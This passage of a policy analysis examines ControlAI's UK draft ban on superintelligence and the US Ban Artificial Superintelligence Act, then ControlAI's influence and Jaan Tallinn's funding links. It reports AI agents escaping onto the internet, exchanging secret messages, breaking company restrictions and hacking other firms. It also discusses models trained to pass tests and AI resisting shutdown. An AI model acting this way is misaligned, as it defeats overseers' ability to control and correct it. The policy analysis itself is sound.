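Inspectors could enter business premises, copy records and test AI systems. They could order the company not to watch the tests or keep the results, which would make it harder for developers to train a model to pass. The minister could issue a notice suspending work if they reasonably believed that someone had broken the rules or was likely to, and that continuing the work risked contributing to superintelligence. The draft sets no limit on how long the suspension may last.

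An emergency direction could stop work that broke no rules if a precursor skill was approaching a level that posed a material risk to national security. It would last up to six months, and the minister could renew it after giving Parliament the reasons. The kill switch amendment Sobel proposed in March partly overlaps with this power. The draft includes no right of appeal against suspension notices or emergency directions, so a company would presumably have to seek judicial review.

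Building, deploying or operating superintelligence would carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with a further daily fine if the offence continues. On conviction, the court would have to confiscate the models, data and hardware involved, and would normally order their destruction. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research. Concealing information from the government or defying its notices would carry up to two years in prison.

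Staff could be liable as well as companies. Clause 22 treats anyone who participates in activities that contribute to another person's offence as having committed it. To avoid liability, they would have to show that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who suspected they were contributing to an offence and stayed in the job would fail the second test.

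The draft would require the minister to set up a scheme for reporting accidents without fear of prosecution, and another to protect whistleblowers. The act would come into force three months after becoming law, but the minister would have six months to create these schemes. For up to three months, someone who discovered an accidental breach could therefore face prosecution without that protection.

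### Reach beyond the UK

A person commits an offence only if the activities take place in the UK, but clause 38 defines this broadly. It covers activities where a substantial part of the "technical, computational, operational or organisational steps" happens in the UK. The law could therefore apply to an AI company with its research leadership in London and its data centre in Texas, or to an executive abroad who directed work in Britain. Work carried out wholly overseas is exempt.

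This leaves most of the world's advanced AI development outside the ban, so clause 32 of the draft would oblige the minister to seek a treaty prohibiting superintelligence everywhere, with inspections and "measures to induce the accession of non-parties". The government would have to hold at least one ministerial meeting every six months and report to Parliament each year. It would also have to prepare and rehearse plans in case it discovered that somebody had built a superintelligent system or was about to.

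The duty is to seek an agreement, so a government that tried and failed would not break the law. The draft names only the Five Eyes states, the intelligence alliance of the UK, US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. China, which would have to take part in any worldwide ban, comes under "such other states" as the minister considers appropriate.

### Procedure and prospects

Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher argue briefly for a proposed law. It gives the proposal some publicity but no right to further time in the Commons. To become law, the bill would need to pass its second reading (the first debate on its principles), detailed scrutiny and a final vote in the Commons, and then the same stages in the Lords.

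Few private member's bills get that far. Those introduced in this way are unlikely to progress unless they are near the top of the day's list or everyone is expected to agree, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks parliamentary business. Often only bills from MPs who won a place in a ballot have a chance, because those take priority at second reading.

One hostile MP can usually block the others. When debating time runs out, the clerk reads the titles of the remaining bills, and if an MP calls "Object", the bill cannot go forward without debate. Westminster Brief, which reproduces the parliamentary record, shows this happening to several bills in a row at a sitting in 2025, including Zero Hour's Climate and Nature Bill, whose debate moved to May 2026.

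The Commons scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill for 13 November 2026. There seems to be no report of a debate that day or of any later stage, so the bill had probably not advanced by early December. It will lapse if the parliamentary session ends before it passes. Its prospects are unlikely to change without government support, since ministers control most of the Commons' time. Backbenchers often propose such bills to raise awareness of an issue, as MLex noted the day before Sobel introduced this one.

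### The letter and the government's answer

ControlAI published the appeal to Burnham, which is dated 11 September. Its signatories come from several parties and include Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, and, according to Stan, 15 former ministers. John McDonnell and the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith also signed. The signatories asked the prime minister to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing" for an international agreement.

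The government had already refused the first request. On 8 September it said the ban was not the "right approach" but left room for narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Its position had changed little since the previous December, when the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and that the AI Security Institute was building an evidence base (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

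By the Labour conference in the autumn, Narayan was AI minister and attended Cabinet. He said there that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to develop the most advanced language models in the country.

The point about infrastructure may be right for now, but governments usually want to end that kind of shortage. The point about copyright is weak. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS whom Breese quotes, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Companies may train on material they own or license. If they use other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but the company is unlikely to have committed a crime. Copyright also has nothing to do with how dangerous a model is, so a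 superintelligent system trained entirely on licensed books would be lawful.

Pressure on ministers continued through the autumn. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to use a Commons debate on 26 October to ask for an international agreement and restrictions on superintelligent AI, according to Mansfield (2026) in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*. According to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" when questioned in the Commons about reports that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the government's testers.

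By 30 November his language was much closer to Sobel's. He told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself beyond human control, Self reported. He promised to put AI safety at the top of the G20 agenda and seek agreement on four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and protection against misuse. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

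This meets much of the letter's second request, for international leadership. Burnham did not propose a ban, but his first guardrail, that people should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in, might require one. If ControlAI is right that nobody could do this with superintelligence, a government that enforced the guardrail would have to prohibit superintelligence. The guardrail would allow superintelligence if control turns out to be possible, whereas Sobel's bill would still forbid any system that met its definition.

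### Two committees that want a law without a ban

Two parliamentary committees were also pressing ministers for a different kind of AI legislation. Sobel chairs the first, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses. The committee agreed its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), on 9 September, the day after Sobel introduced his bill, and published it on 14 September.

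The Joint Committee on Human Rights is concerned with what AI does to people now. According to its summary of the findings, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), current law applies mainly to those who use AI rather than those who design it, and regulators cannot test a system before release or block it. The committee wants duties that increase with the risk, a requirement to tell people when AI is involved in decisions about them, and a single independent regulator with power to punish. High-risk systems would need approval in advance.

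It would prohibit some uses outright, and candidates include subliminal techniques and the misuse of biometric data. *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) adds AI that infers people's emotions. These bans cover uses of AI, whereas Sobel's bill bans a level of capability. An MP can consistently want both, but the committee's other members did not endorse Sobel's bill by agreeing to the report's 20 recommendations, which would make sense even if superintelligence never arrived. The government had two months to reply.

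The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which Liam Byrne chairs, came closer to ControlAI's subject in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026. The report finds that the most capable models are advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks, and it identifies ten gaps in British law. For example, the AI Security Institute has no legal right to examine a model before release and depends on companies' cooperation. The UK also lacks adequate controls on how companies train and use models internally, a duty to report serious incidents, and a power to halt deployment.

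ControlAI's draft would fill several of these gaps, at least for the most dangerous systems, through inspections, protection for whistleblowers and a power to stop work. The committee suggests establishing similar powers through five approaches that should work together: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. None requires Parliament to define superintelligence or to accept that it would be uncontrollable. That makes the committee's plan easier for a government to adopt, but it also leaves open what a regulator should do if a developer could not show that a superintelligent system was safe.

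### The case for the bill

Des Browne, a former defence secretary who spent much of his career on nuclear disarmament, argues for a ban in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI. He begins with the first nuclear test, in 1945. Some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Today, Browne argues, leading AI scientists are warning that the risk from AI is real and that there is no technical means in sight of controlling AI more intelligent than people.

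He adds that superintelligent AI could copy itself, improve itself and refuse to be switched off. A nuclear weapon is an instrument that can do none of these things, and even so the world has avoided nuclear war partly by luck. He argues that no state would gain from a technology that no state could control, so in principle all of them should be able to agree to prohibit it. He says Britain should ban it at home first and then build a coalition.

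The comparison with 1945 is weaker than Browne suggests. The physicists could calculate whether the specific mechanism they feared would work. Nobody can do the same for superintelligence, and experts disagree about the danger. In its letter to Burnham, the AI Security Institute is more cautious than Browne. It finds "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, but describes its view that AI could escape human control as highly uncertain. Browne could reply that this uncertainty is enough, because the physicists went ahead only with good reason to think the test was safe, and AI developers have no comparable assurance.

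His claim about shared interests has a bigger gap. States would agree if they all believed that superintelligence was uncontrollable, but a government that thought it could control its own system, or feared that a rival would cheat, would have a reason to continue development. So a treaty needs both a shared view of the danger and a way to check compliance. The draft bill calls for verification but does not explain how it would work.

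Browne's position also differs slightly from the bill. He signed the 2025 public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public consents to it. ControlAI's draft has no such condition, so the ban would continue until Parliament repealed it.

### The case against

The most serious objection is that the bill would impose broad restrictions in Britain but prevent very little elsewhere. Most leading developers are American or Chinese and, as the Business Committee notes, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Chinese companies increasingly release models whose weights anyone can download, which makes them difficult to control after release. If superintelligence is developed, it will probably be developed abroad, and Clause 38 would not apply to a project wholly overseas. Lord Markham argued in January that a ban by one country restrains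 only those who obey it.

The bill would affect work that companies are doing now, as well as superintelligence. It would make automated AI research a crime punishable by life imprisonment, and put anyone who improved an AI's hacking skills at risk of prosecution. Some of this work might move to another country, where the British government would have no power to inspect it. Supporters sometimes reply that a ban would do little harm because nobody is about to build superintelligence in Britain, but that argument applies only to the ban on superintelligence itself.

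Sobel argues in PoliticsHome that the bill is a beginning. He concedes that it "may not, on its own, deliver an international agreement" but says it would force the government to face the threat. A country will also be more convincing when it asks others to give up superintelligence if it has already done so itself, and Britain has some standing because it hosted the first AI safety summit and created the first AI safety institute. This is a reasonable argument for banning superintelligence, but it less clearly supports the precursor rules, which impose most of the burden. Without those rules, though, the ban would be very hard to enforce, because the authorities could act only once someone was close to building a system they might not be able to stop.

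## The US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States. Unlike ControlAI's UK draft, it would also stop work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. TIME's sentence about consultation is the only direct evidence that ControlAI had a part in the bill. Any other evidence of the group's influence has to come from the bill's text.

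### From the announcement to the full bill

Sanders and Casar issued a press release and a one-page summary of the proposal on 3 September. Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

The press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office relied heavily on recent accidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases of their AI escaping control and hacking into other companies' systems. In July, according to the release, more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their promises. Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if they could no longer do it safely,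 and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023.

The full text came out on 23 September and is much more specific than the one-page summary. It adds a list of precursor traits and a system of charters for AI companies. Ji, RedState and Townhall all wrote about the bill's origins before that date, so they could have compared ControlAI's UK draft with the summary but not with the full text.

### Two tests for superintelligence

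A system counts as superintelligent under the bill if it passes either of two tests, one based on ability and the other on danger.

The sponsors' own documents defined the ability test differently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary, covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as any system that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release of the same day referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence".

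Reports on the full bill all describe a system that surpasses humans, not one that only matches them. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in the Associated Press story *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also used "exceeds", and Stan described a system that "beats" human performance in most domains or tasks. These are paraphrases, and a reporter might drop "match" from "match or exceed", but three reporters are unlikely to have done so. The bill's standard is therefore almost certainly "exceeds", with "match" appearing only in the summary.

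The difference between the summary's wording and the bill's matters for AI that already exists. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill, OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president said might be artificial general intelligence (explained by Roll Call as AI that could equal human reasoning). If he was right, Astra would have been illegal under the summary's wording but not necessarily under the bill's. The bill's wording still leaves open which humans to compare a system with, and AI that outperforms the average adult at most tasks may not outperform a specialist at any of them.

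The danger test covers a system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The summary mentioned only disempowerment, and gave overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example. In *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a post on a personal technology blog, Ganglani (2026) suggests that a narrow model able to design a pathogen would arguably meet this test. That is doubtful, because the system would have to be able to carry out the plan as well as make it. The rules on precursors would probably cover such a model anyway.

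### The precursor traits

The bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to an article by Del Schlangen in the libertarian magazine Reason. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them. Deployment includes use inside the company that built the system.

Reason and Roll Call between them describe five of the traits:

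- automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift", or practical help, to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth may be the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the sponsors named as a dangerous ability on 3 September.

This part of the bill applies very widely because it bans possessing and funding such systems. A university could break the law without training anything if it kept a copy of a downloadable model with one of the traits, and an investor could break it by funding such a system.

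Some of the traits are also hard to define. Ganglani points out that software that automatically tries different training settings and keeps the best ones is already a weak form of self-improvement. Engineers have used such software for years. A regulator would have to decide how much automation to allow.

### The pause and the new department

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations, a figure Stan takes from the sponsors' section-by-section summary. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. By outside estimates, leading developers had passed this threshold by 2023, so the pause would affect the next flagship model of every large AI company. Most specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans, fall far below it.

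The pause would begin at once and end when the Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The reports include no deadline for either, which would give the president a lot of control over how long the pause lasts. An administration could prolong it by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by hurrying through weak rules.

After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department before it could build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. Charters carry a risk of regulatory capture, because a large company can handle the paperwork more easily than a new rival.

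The department would also monitor advanced systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, according to Sanders and Casar. If someone built a superintelligent system, the department would oversee its destruction. A board of AI experts would give the department independent advice.

### Penalties and foreign policy

Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty Sanders and Casar compared with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason found that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. That matters because developers often cannot predict which abilities a new model will have. A company that knew its last model could hack, and trained a stronger one without precautions, might be reckless even if it did not intend to build a hacking system.

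Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which Ganglani describes as dissolution by a court. He contrasts it with the EU's AI Act, which relies on fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A rich company can treat a fine, but not dissolution, as a cost of doing business.

The bill would also require the department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. The one-page summary also lists export controls and coordination with allies as methods the US would use.

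### What "consulted" means

TIME's sentence about the consultation, as Ji quoted it, gives no source. It appeared on 8 September, 15 days before the full bill did. If it is right, at least some of the consultation took place before the text was public, and perhaps before it was finished.

No public source shows which part of the bill ControlAI commented on. It could have been the definition, the precursor traits, the treaty provisions or only the general idea of a ban. The press release and one-page summary do not name ControlAI or any other outside adviser, but sponsors rarely list the people who commented on a bill.

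The consultation is plausible. ControlAI had already briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff, and it had just written its own ban on superintelligence, so an office preparing one would have had good reason to consult it.

Bolt offered no evidence that the group had supplied any text. There also seems to be no public list of other groups that the sponsors consulted, so it is unclear whether ControlAI was one of many advisers or one of very few, and therefore how much influence it had.

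The sponsors gave the Associated Press a statement in which a number of experts and current employees of AI companies supported the bill. Cappelletti names two of them. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, and objected to "playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, considered "an existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome on the current path, and said he was not speaking for his employer. Neither man is reported to have helped write the bill.

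Some groups that share ControlAI's worry did not back the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit" for taking superintelligence seriously, but he said "a more measured approach is necessary". Earlier in September he had called for an enforceable deal on AI between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

### The UK and US bills compared

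The two bills share an aim and differ in most of the machinery. The UK column below describes ControlAI's draft of May 2026.

| | UK draft | US bill |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | Can seriously damage UK security by defeating or getting around the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police | Exceeds human cognition in most domains, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity |
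| Precursors | Computing power, four skills, and automated AI research | Six traits, including automated AI research, hacking and deception |
| Rule on precursors | Reporting for computing power, precautions for skills, a ban on automated research | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of the traits |
| General pause | None | Applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations |
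| Regulator | Home Secretary | New Department of Artificial Intelligence |
| Maximum prison term | Life | 20 years |
| Penalty for companies | Fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover | Dissolution |
| Treaty aim | Minister must seek a worldwide ban with inspections | Department must work with the State Department towards a worldwide ban |

Both bills use the word "precursor", restrict AI that can hack, mislead people or automate AI research, and punish recklessness. ControlAI's advice might explain this overlap, but there are other possible explanations. Leading AI companies already track hacking, biological weapons and automated research under their safety policies, so an adviser from almost any AI safety group could have suggested a similar list. ControlAI's draft had also been online since May, so Sanders's staff could have borrowed from it without speaking to the group.

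The one-page summary's reference to "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" is the closest match in substance to the UK draft's definition, which depends on a system's power to defeat the state. The phrase does not appear in reports on the full bill. The sponsors may have dropped it, or reporters may have left it out.

An unusual phrase or a mistake that appears in both texts would be much stronger evidence. ControlAI's draft contains several faulty cross-references, and if the US bill had copied one, there would be little doubt about the passage's source. Nobody seems to have reported a match of either kind.

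The differences between ControlAI's draft and the US bill count against the claim that the bill was "drafted in London". A general pause, a new department and a definition that includes a measure of intelligence are all central to the US bill, but ControlAI's draft has none of them. ControlAI's preferred definition, which covers AI that can "autonomously compromise national security", doesn't appear in any account of the US text.

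But the differences do not show that ControlAI had little influence. An adviser can persuade a sponsor to remove a clause, which leaves no trace in the final text. The sponsors changed "match or exceed" to "exceeds", for example, and nothing public shows whether somebody persuaded them or they thought of it themselves. Dated drafts with comments would settle the question, as would a detailed statement from either sponsor's office. American lobbying reports can show that a group worked on a bill but not what wording it suggested.

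### Would the bill outlaw today's AI?

Reason's main objection is that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. OpenAI's Astra is a good test of this claim because it was among the leading models in late 2026.

| Test in the bill | Evidence | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds human cognition in most domains | OpenAI's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence | Arguable |
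| Can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment | No public demonstration | Probably not |
| Automates or greatly accelerates AI research | The sponsors say that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" | Probably |
| Gets around restrictions to hack | OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI hacked other companies | Probably |
| Helps design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | The sponsors say that people have used AI to create new viruses | Possibly |
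| Deceives humans | OpenAI's agents exchanged secret messages in July | Yes, if the ability is enough |
| Modifies its own functions | An AI agent can rewrite its own tools and instructions, but this may not count | Unclear |
| Subverts shutdown (the likely sixth trait) | The July agents broke restrictions, which is different from refusing to stop | Unclear |

Some of this evidence is indirect. The July agents predate Astra's release, though a newer model from the same company is probably at least as capable. The best measurement of automated research concerns Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development.

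The case that Astra meets the ability test would be strong if the standard is an average person, and weaker if it is a specialist in each field. Ganglani argues that no current model comes close to meeting it, because the best ones still fail at tasks that a competent intern can do. But a system can fail at some tasks and still exceed humans at most tasks.

The precursor rules are a bigger problem for Astra, because one trait is enough to trigger them. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a model which speeds up some steps of research does not automate "the process" of research, or that a model which has learned to refuse hacking requests does not "display" the hacking trait. Both arguments are reasonable, but OpenAI would need to win on every trait on the list. Deception is especially hard to dispute, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked. The bill's full wording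 may be narrower than Roll Call's brief description.

So Reason is probably right that the bill would outlaw current leading systems, though more through the precursor rules than the definition of superintelligence. The sponsors say in their press release that current models can do two of the things on the list, which strongly supports this reading. The UK draft is more lenient. Existing models would stay legal, and the heaviest penalties for precursors apply to doing automated research rather than to a system that could be used for it.

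The sponsors might answer that companies could keep their models if they removed the dangerous abilities under the new department's supervision. This could work for knowledge of pathogens, which developers can filter out of training data. It is much less promising for automated research, because that ability comes largely from programming skill, and removing that skill would also remove much of what customers pay for.

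The bill's charters and approvals are based on the assumption that companies will build advanced AI once the department has set its rules. But any system powerful enough to need approval would probably display a trait that makes it illegal. If the sponsors want any systems to be licensed, they will need to raise the threshold for the traits or exempt approved systems.

### The cost to innovation

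Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, said on the day of the announcement that "banning advances in artificial intelligence would be a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for American families. He said a ban made no sense when politicians were focused on making life affordable.

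Castro was responding to an outline, and "banning advances" is too broad a description of the full bill. Casar told reporters on 23 September that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". The threshold of 10^25 operations supports his claim, since researchers could still develop smaller systems for medicine.

That reply only partly answers the objection. Scientists increasingly use the same general-purpose models that the pause would hold back. The precursor rules also have no reported size threshold, so a small system could be illegal if it displayed one of the traits. A biology model that helped to design vaccines might break the rule on biological weapons, because the two kinds of work use some of the same knowledge.

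A one-year pause would delay some discoveries, but one that continued because nobody had staffed the department could do lasting damage. The sponsors would accept a considerable delay because they think huge numbers of people could die without one. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller will find Castro's argument more persuasive.

The other economic worry is that the US would fall behind China. Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and again opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He reportedly answered that voluntary commitments, based on companies' own tolerance for risk, are "not how this works in any other industry".

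That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't address what happens if China carries on. Under the bill, the US would seek a worldwide ban and use export controls in the meantime. The American pause would begin at once, though, while a treaty could take years. Sanders urged Trump to discuss limits on AI, including a ban on superintelligence, with Xi, who was visiting Washington that week. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a more modest agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

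### Prospects after the midterms

Cappelletti reported that the bill faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress, and that lawmakers had struggled to agree even on less sweeping rules. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives saw the ban as a top priority for potential Democratic presidential candidates as well as for Congress. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said.

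Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends, so Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it. A Democratic majority makes hearings and a committee vote more likely, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Trump could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. Without substantial Republican support, a full ban is very unlikely to become law while he is president.

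Casar seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. Early in November he posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In a podcast interview released on 11 November, he proposed a "skinny bill" on the subject. He called it "a really important priority" for the new Congress and thought it might win some Republican votes, Reason reported. He said the restriction would last "until we have better control on the situation", so it sounds more like a pause than a permanent ban.

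A bill on recursive self-improvement alone would be shorter than the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but it could still affect the leading companies severely, because they already use AI to help build its successors. It would also need to define the term. When the interviewer asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. The bill's closest provision lists automating or greatly accelerating AI research as a trait, which would raise the same problem for current models.

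ControlAI's UK draft would instead allow AI-assisted research as long as a person approves each important stage. A rule like that would let companies keep their models but restrict how they use them, which might be easier for Republicans to accept. If Casar's next bill included the rule in similar words, that would be better evidence of ControlAI's influence than anything reported about the first bill.

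## The funding claim: Jaan Tallinn, Anthropic and ControlAI

The claim on Substack and in Ji's thread is that Jaan Tallinn, ControlAI's only publicly named funder, led Anthropic's first large investment round, the Series A. This implies that someone who profits from Anthropic is paying for a campaign that will help it. There is good evidence for Tallinn's link to Anthropic, but much less for his link to ControlAI. Whether the campaign would help Anthropic depends on which rules it gets passed.

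### The Series A and the stake

Anthropic named Tallinn as the lead investor when it announced its $124 million funding round in 2021. A lead investor usually negotiates the terms and often contributes the most. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Tallinn's own share does not seem to be public.

Accounts differ on who approached whom. Semafor reported that Tallinn contacted Dario Amodei as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start a company. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026) ("How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire"), Amodei was looking for investors in early 2021 and approached Tallinn, among others. The two accounts may describe different conversations.

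Tallinn didn't take a seat on Anthropic's board. He argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher he considered "a good representative" of his worries. Ji could still be right that Tallinn was a board observer, since observers can attend meetings but not vote. But investors usually lose observer rights when a company lists its shares, so Ji's description from September may be out of date.

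Anthropic listed in late November 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, described it on 28 November as a $1 trillion public company. Forbes reportedly valued Tallinn's stake at $18.3 billion. If that figure is right and covers only his Anthropic shares, he owns about 1.8% of the company. Longterm Wiki's *Jaan Tallinn* gives a lower estimate of $2 billion to $6 billion or more, which apparently predates the listing. Even at the low estimate, he would have a large financial interest in how governments treat AI companies.

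### Tallinn's support for ControlAI

The main evidence that Tallinn backs ControlAI is the sentence Ji quoted from Wired, that the group "has the support of" Tallinn. In an article about a campaign group, this probably means money, but it could mean a public endorsement. The sentence gives no amount or date, and no account of how any money reached the group.

The most likely route would be the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which handles much of Tallinn's giving. It distributed $34.33 million in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. Several evaluators estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each applicant, and the fund combines their estimates to allocate the money. A grant made this way would be weaker evidence of Tallinn's personal wishes than a direct donation from him.

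The fund publishes its grants, but Tallinn has said that about half of his giving does not appear on its list. He could therefore have funded ControlAI directly without it appearing there, and any grant that is listed might be only part of what he gave. Company accounts would not settle the matter either, because they give totals and do not normally name donors.

Ji's phrase "sole publicly named" may well be accurate, but it means only that no other donor's name is public, which could be true whether Tallinn provided 1% of the budget or 99%. A group with more than 200,000 people on its mailing list could have many small donors, and large ones may prefer to stay anonymous. Tallinn's share matters because ControlAI could lose a donor who supplied 1% of its money without much trouble.

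### ControlAI's budget and the $50 million plan

ControlAI does not seem to have published its current budget. Pay and overheads for a staff of 9 to 15, mostly in London, would probably come to around £1 million a year, excluding advertising. This rough estimate fits the £1 million the group was trying to raise around the turn of 2026.

In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, ControlAI estimates that about $50 million a year would give it "a concrete chance" of achieving an international ban within a few years. It says that more money would keep improving the odds, even beyond $500 million. Governments would still need to negotiate and enforce the ban, and ControlAI sees its own job as bringing together the first coalition of countries willing to do so.

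When the same plan appeared on LessWrong as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one reader complained that the only support for the headline figure was a footnote saying the probabilities came "mostly by gut feeling". The reader thought the rest of the plan was reasonable and withdrew the complaint after the writers changed the title.

Miotti defended the plan against the worry that a bigger team would be less productive. He said ControlAI does not depend on rare talent or political connections, and new recruits start with a tested briefing and a list of supporters to cite. Support in one country also makes it slightly easier to win support in the next. British signatures, for example, gave the group something to show lawmakers in Canada, Germany and the US. In his view, the main risk was the ordinary difficulty of hiring and training people well.

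This is a good argument that ControlAI could collect more signatures, but much weaker support for a 10% chance of a ban. The signatures so far are mostly for binding regulation, and a worldwide ban would need the American and Chinese governments to agree. People who have not yet signed may also be harder to persuade than those who have. Miotti says his estimate already allows for heavier lobbying by AI companies. He notes that Washington lobbyists received nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, so even $50 million a year would leave ControlAI well behind the industry.

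The plan would cost $50 million, about as much as Tallinn gave to all causes in 2024. Longterm Wiki puts that total at $51 million, 86% of it for AI safety. At that level of giving, he could have paid for the plan only by dropping nearly everything else he supports. But if his Anthropic shares are worth $18.3 billion, $50 million is less than 0.3% of them. Anthropic's early shareholders are now among the few people who both worry about superintelligence and could pay for a campaign this large, so ControlAI may become more dependent on them if it grows.

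### Tallinn's own account

Tallinn made his fortune from the sale of Skype in 2009. He was sceptical about the danger from AI until March of that year, when he spent four hours in an airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about it. He later invested more than $100 million in more than 100 startups, and was an early backer and board member of DeepMind. "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care," he told Semafor. He hoped that investors who worried about safety could steer the technology.

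By April 2023 Tallinn thought the strategy had not worked, saying "Plan A failed." He was disappointed that Anthropic and other companies he had funded had not signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had organised the letter. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company's policy was not to sign petitions. Tallinn saw a "dissonance" between the companies' private concern and their public reluctance to act on it.

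He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the leading companies, but said he was "not sure if anyone should be" doing what they do. He'd had doubts from the start. He welcomed a company focused on safety, but also saw it as "proliferation", because another competitor could speed up the race. In 2023, his preferred remedy was for governments to cap the computing power that companies may use to train new models.

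Critics later asked Tallinn online why someone who fears AI would invest in it, and he called this a "fair criticism" if you judge a general policy instead of a single decision. One worried investor's refusal may change nothing, because somebody else will provide the money, but if every worried investor refused, a new company might find it harder to recruit and to present itself as responsible.

In defence of his investment, Tallinn argued that venture capital would have funded Anthropic without him, because well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money. He also argued that he gives more as his wealth grows, and that his AI shares would be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety groups would most need his money.

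Tallinn admitted, however, that his shares were hard to sell, so his policy of investing and giving away the proceeds "does not work too well" if superintelligence arrives very soon. The listing should make the shares easier to sell, though early shareholders usually have to wait some months before they can.

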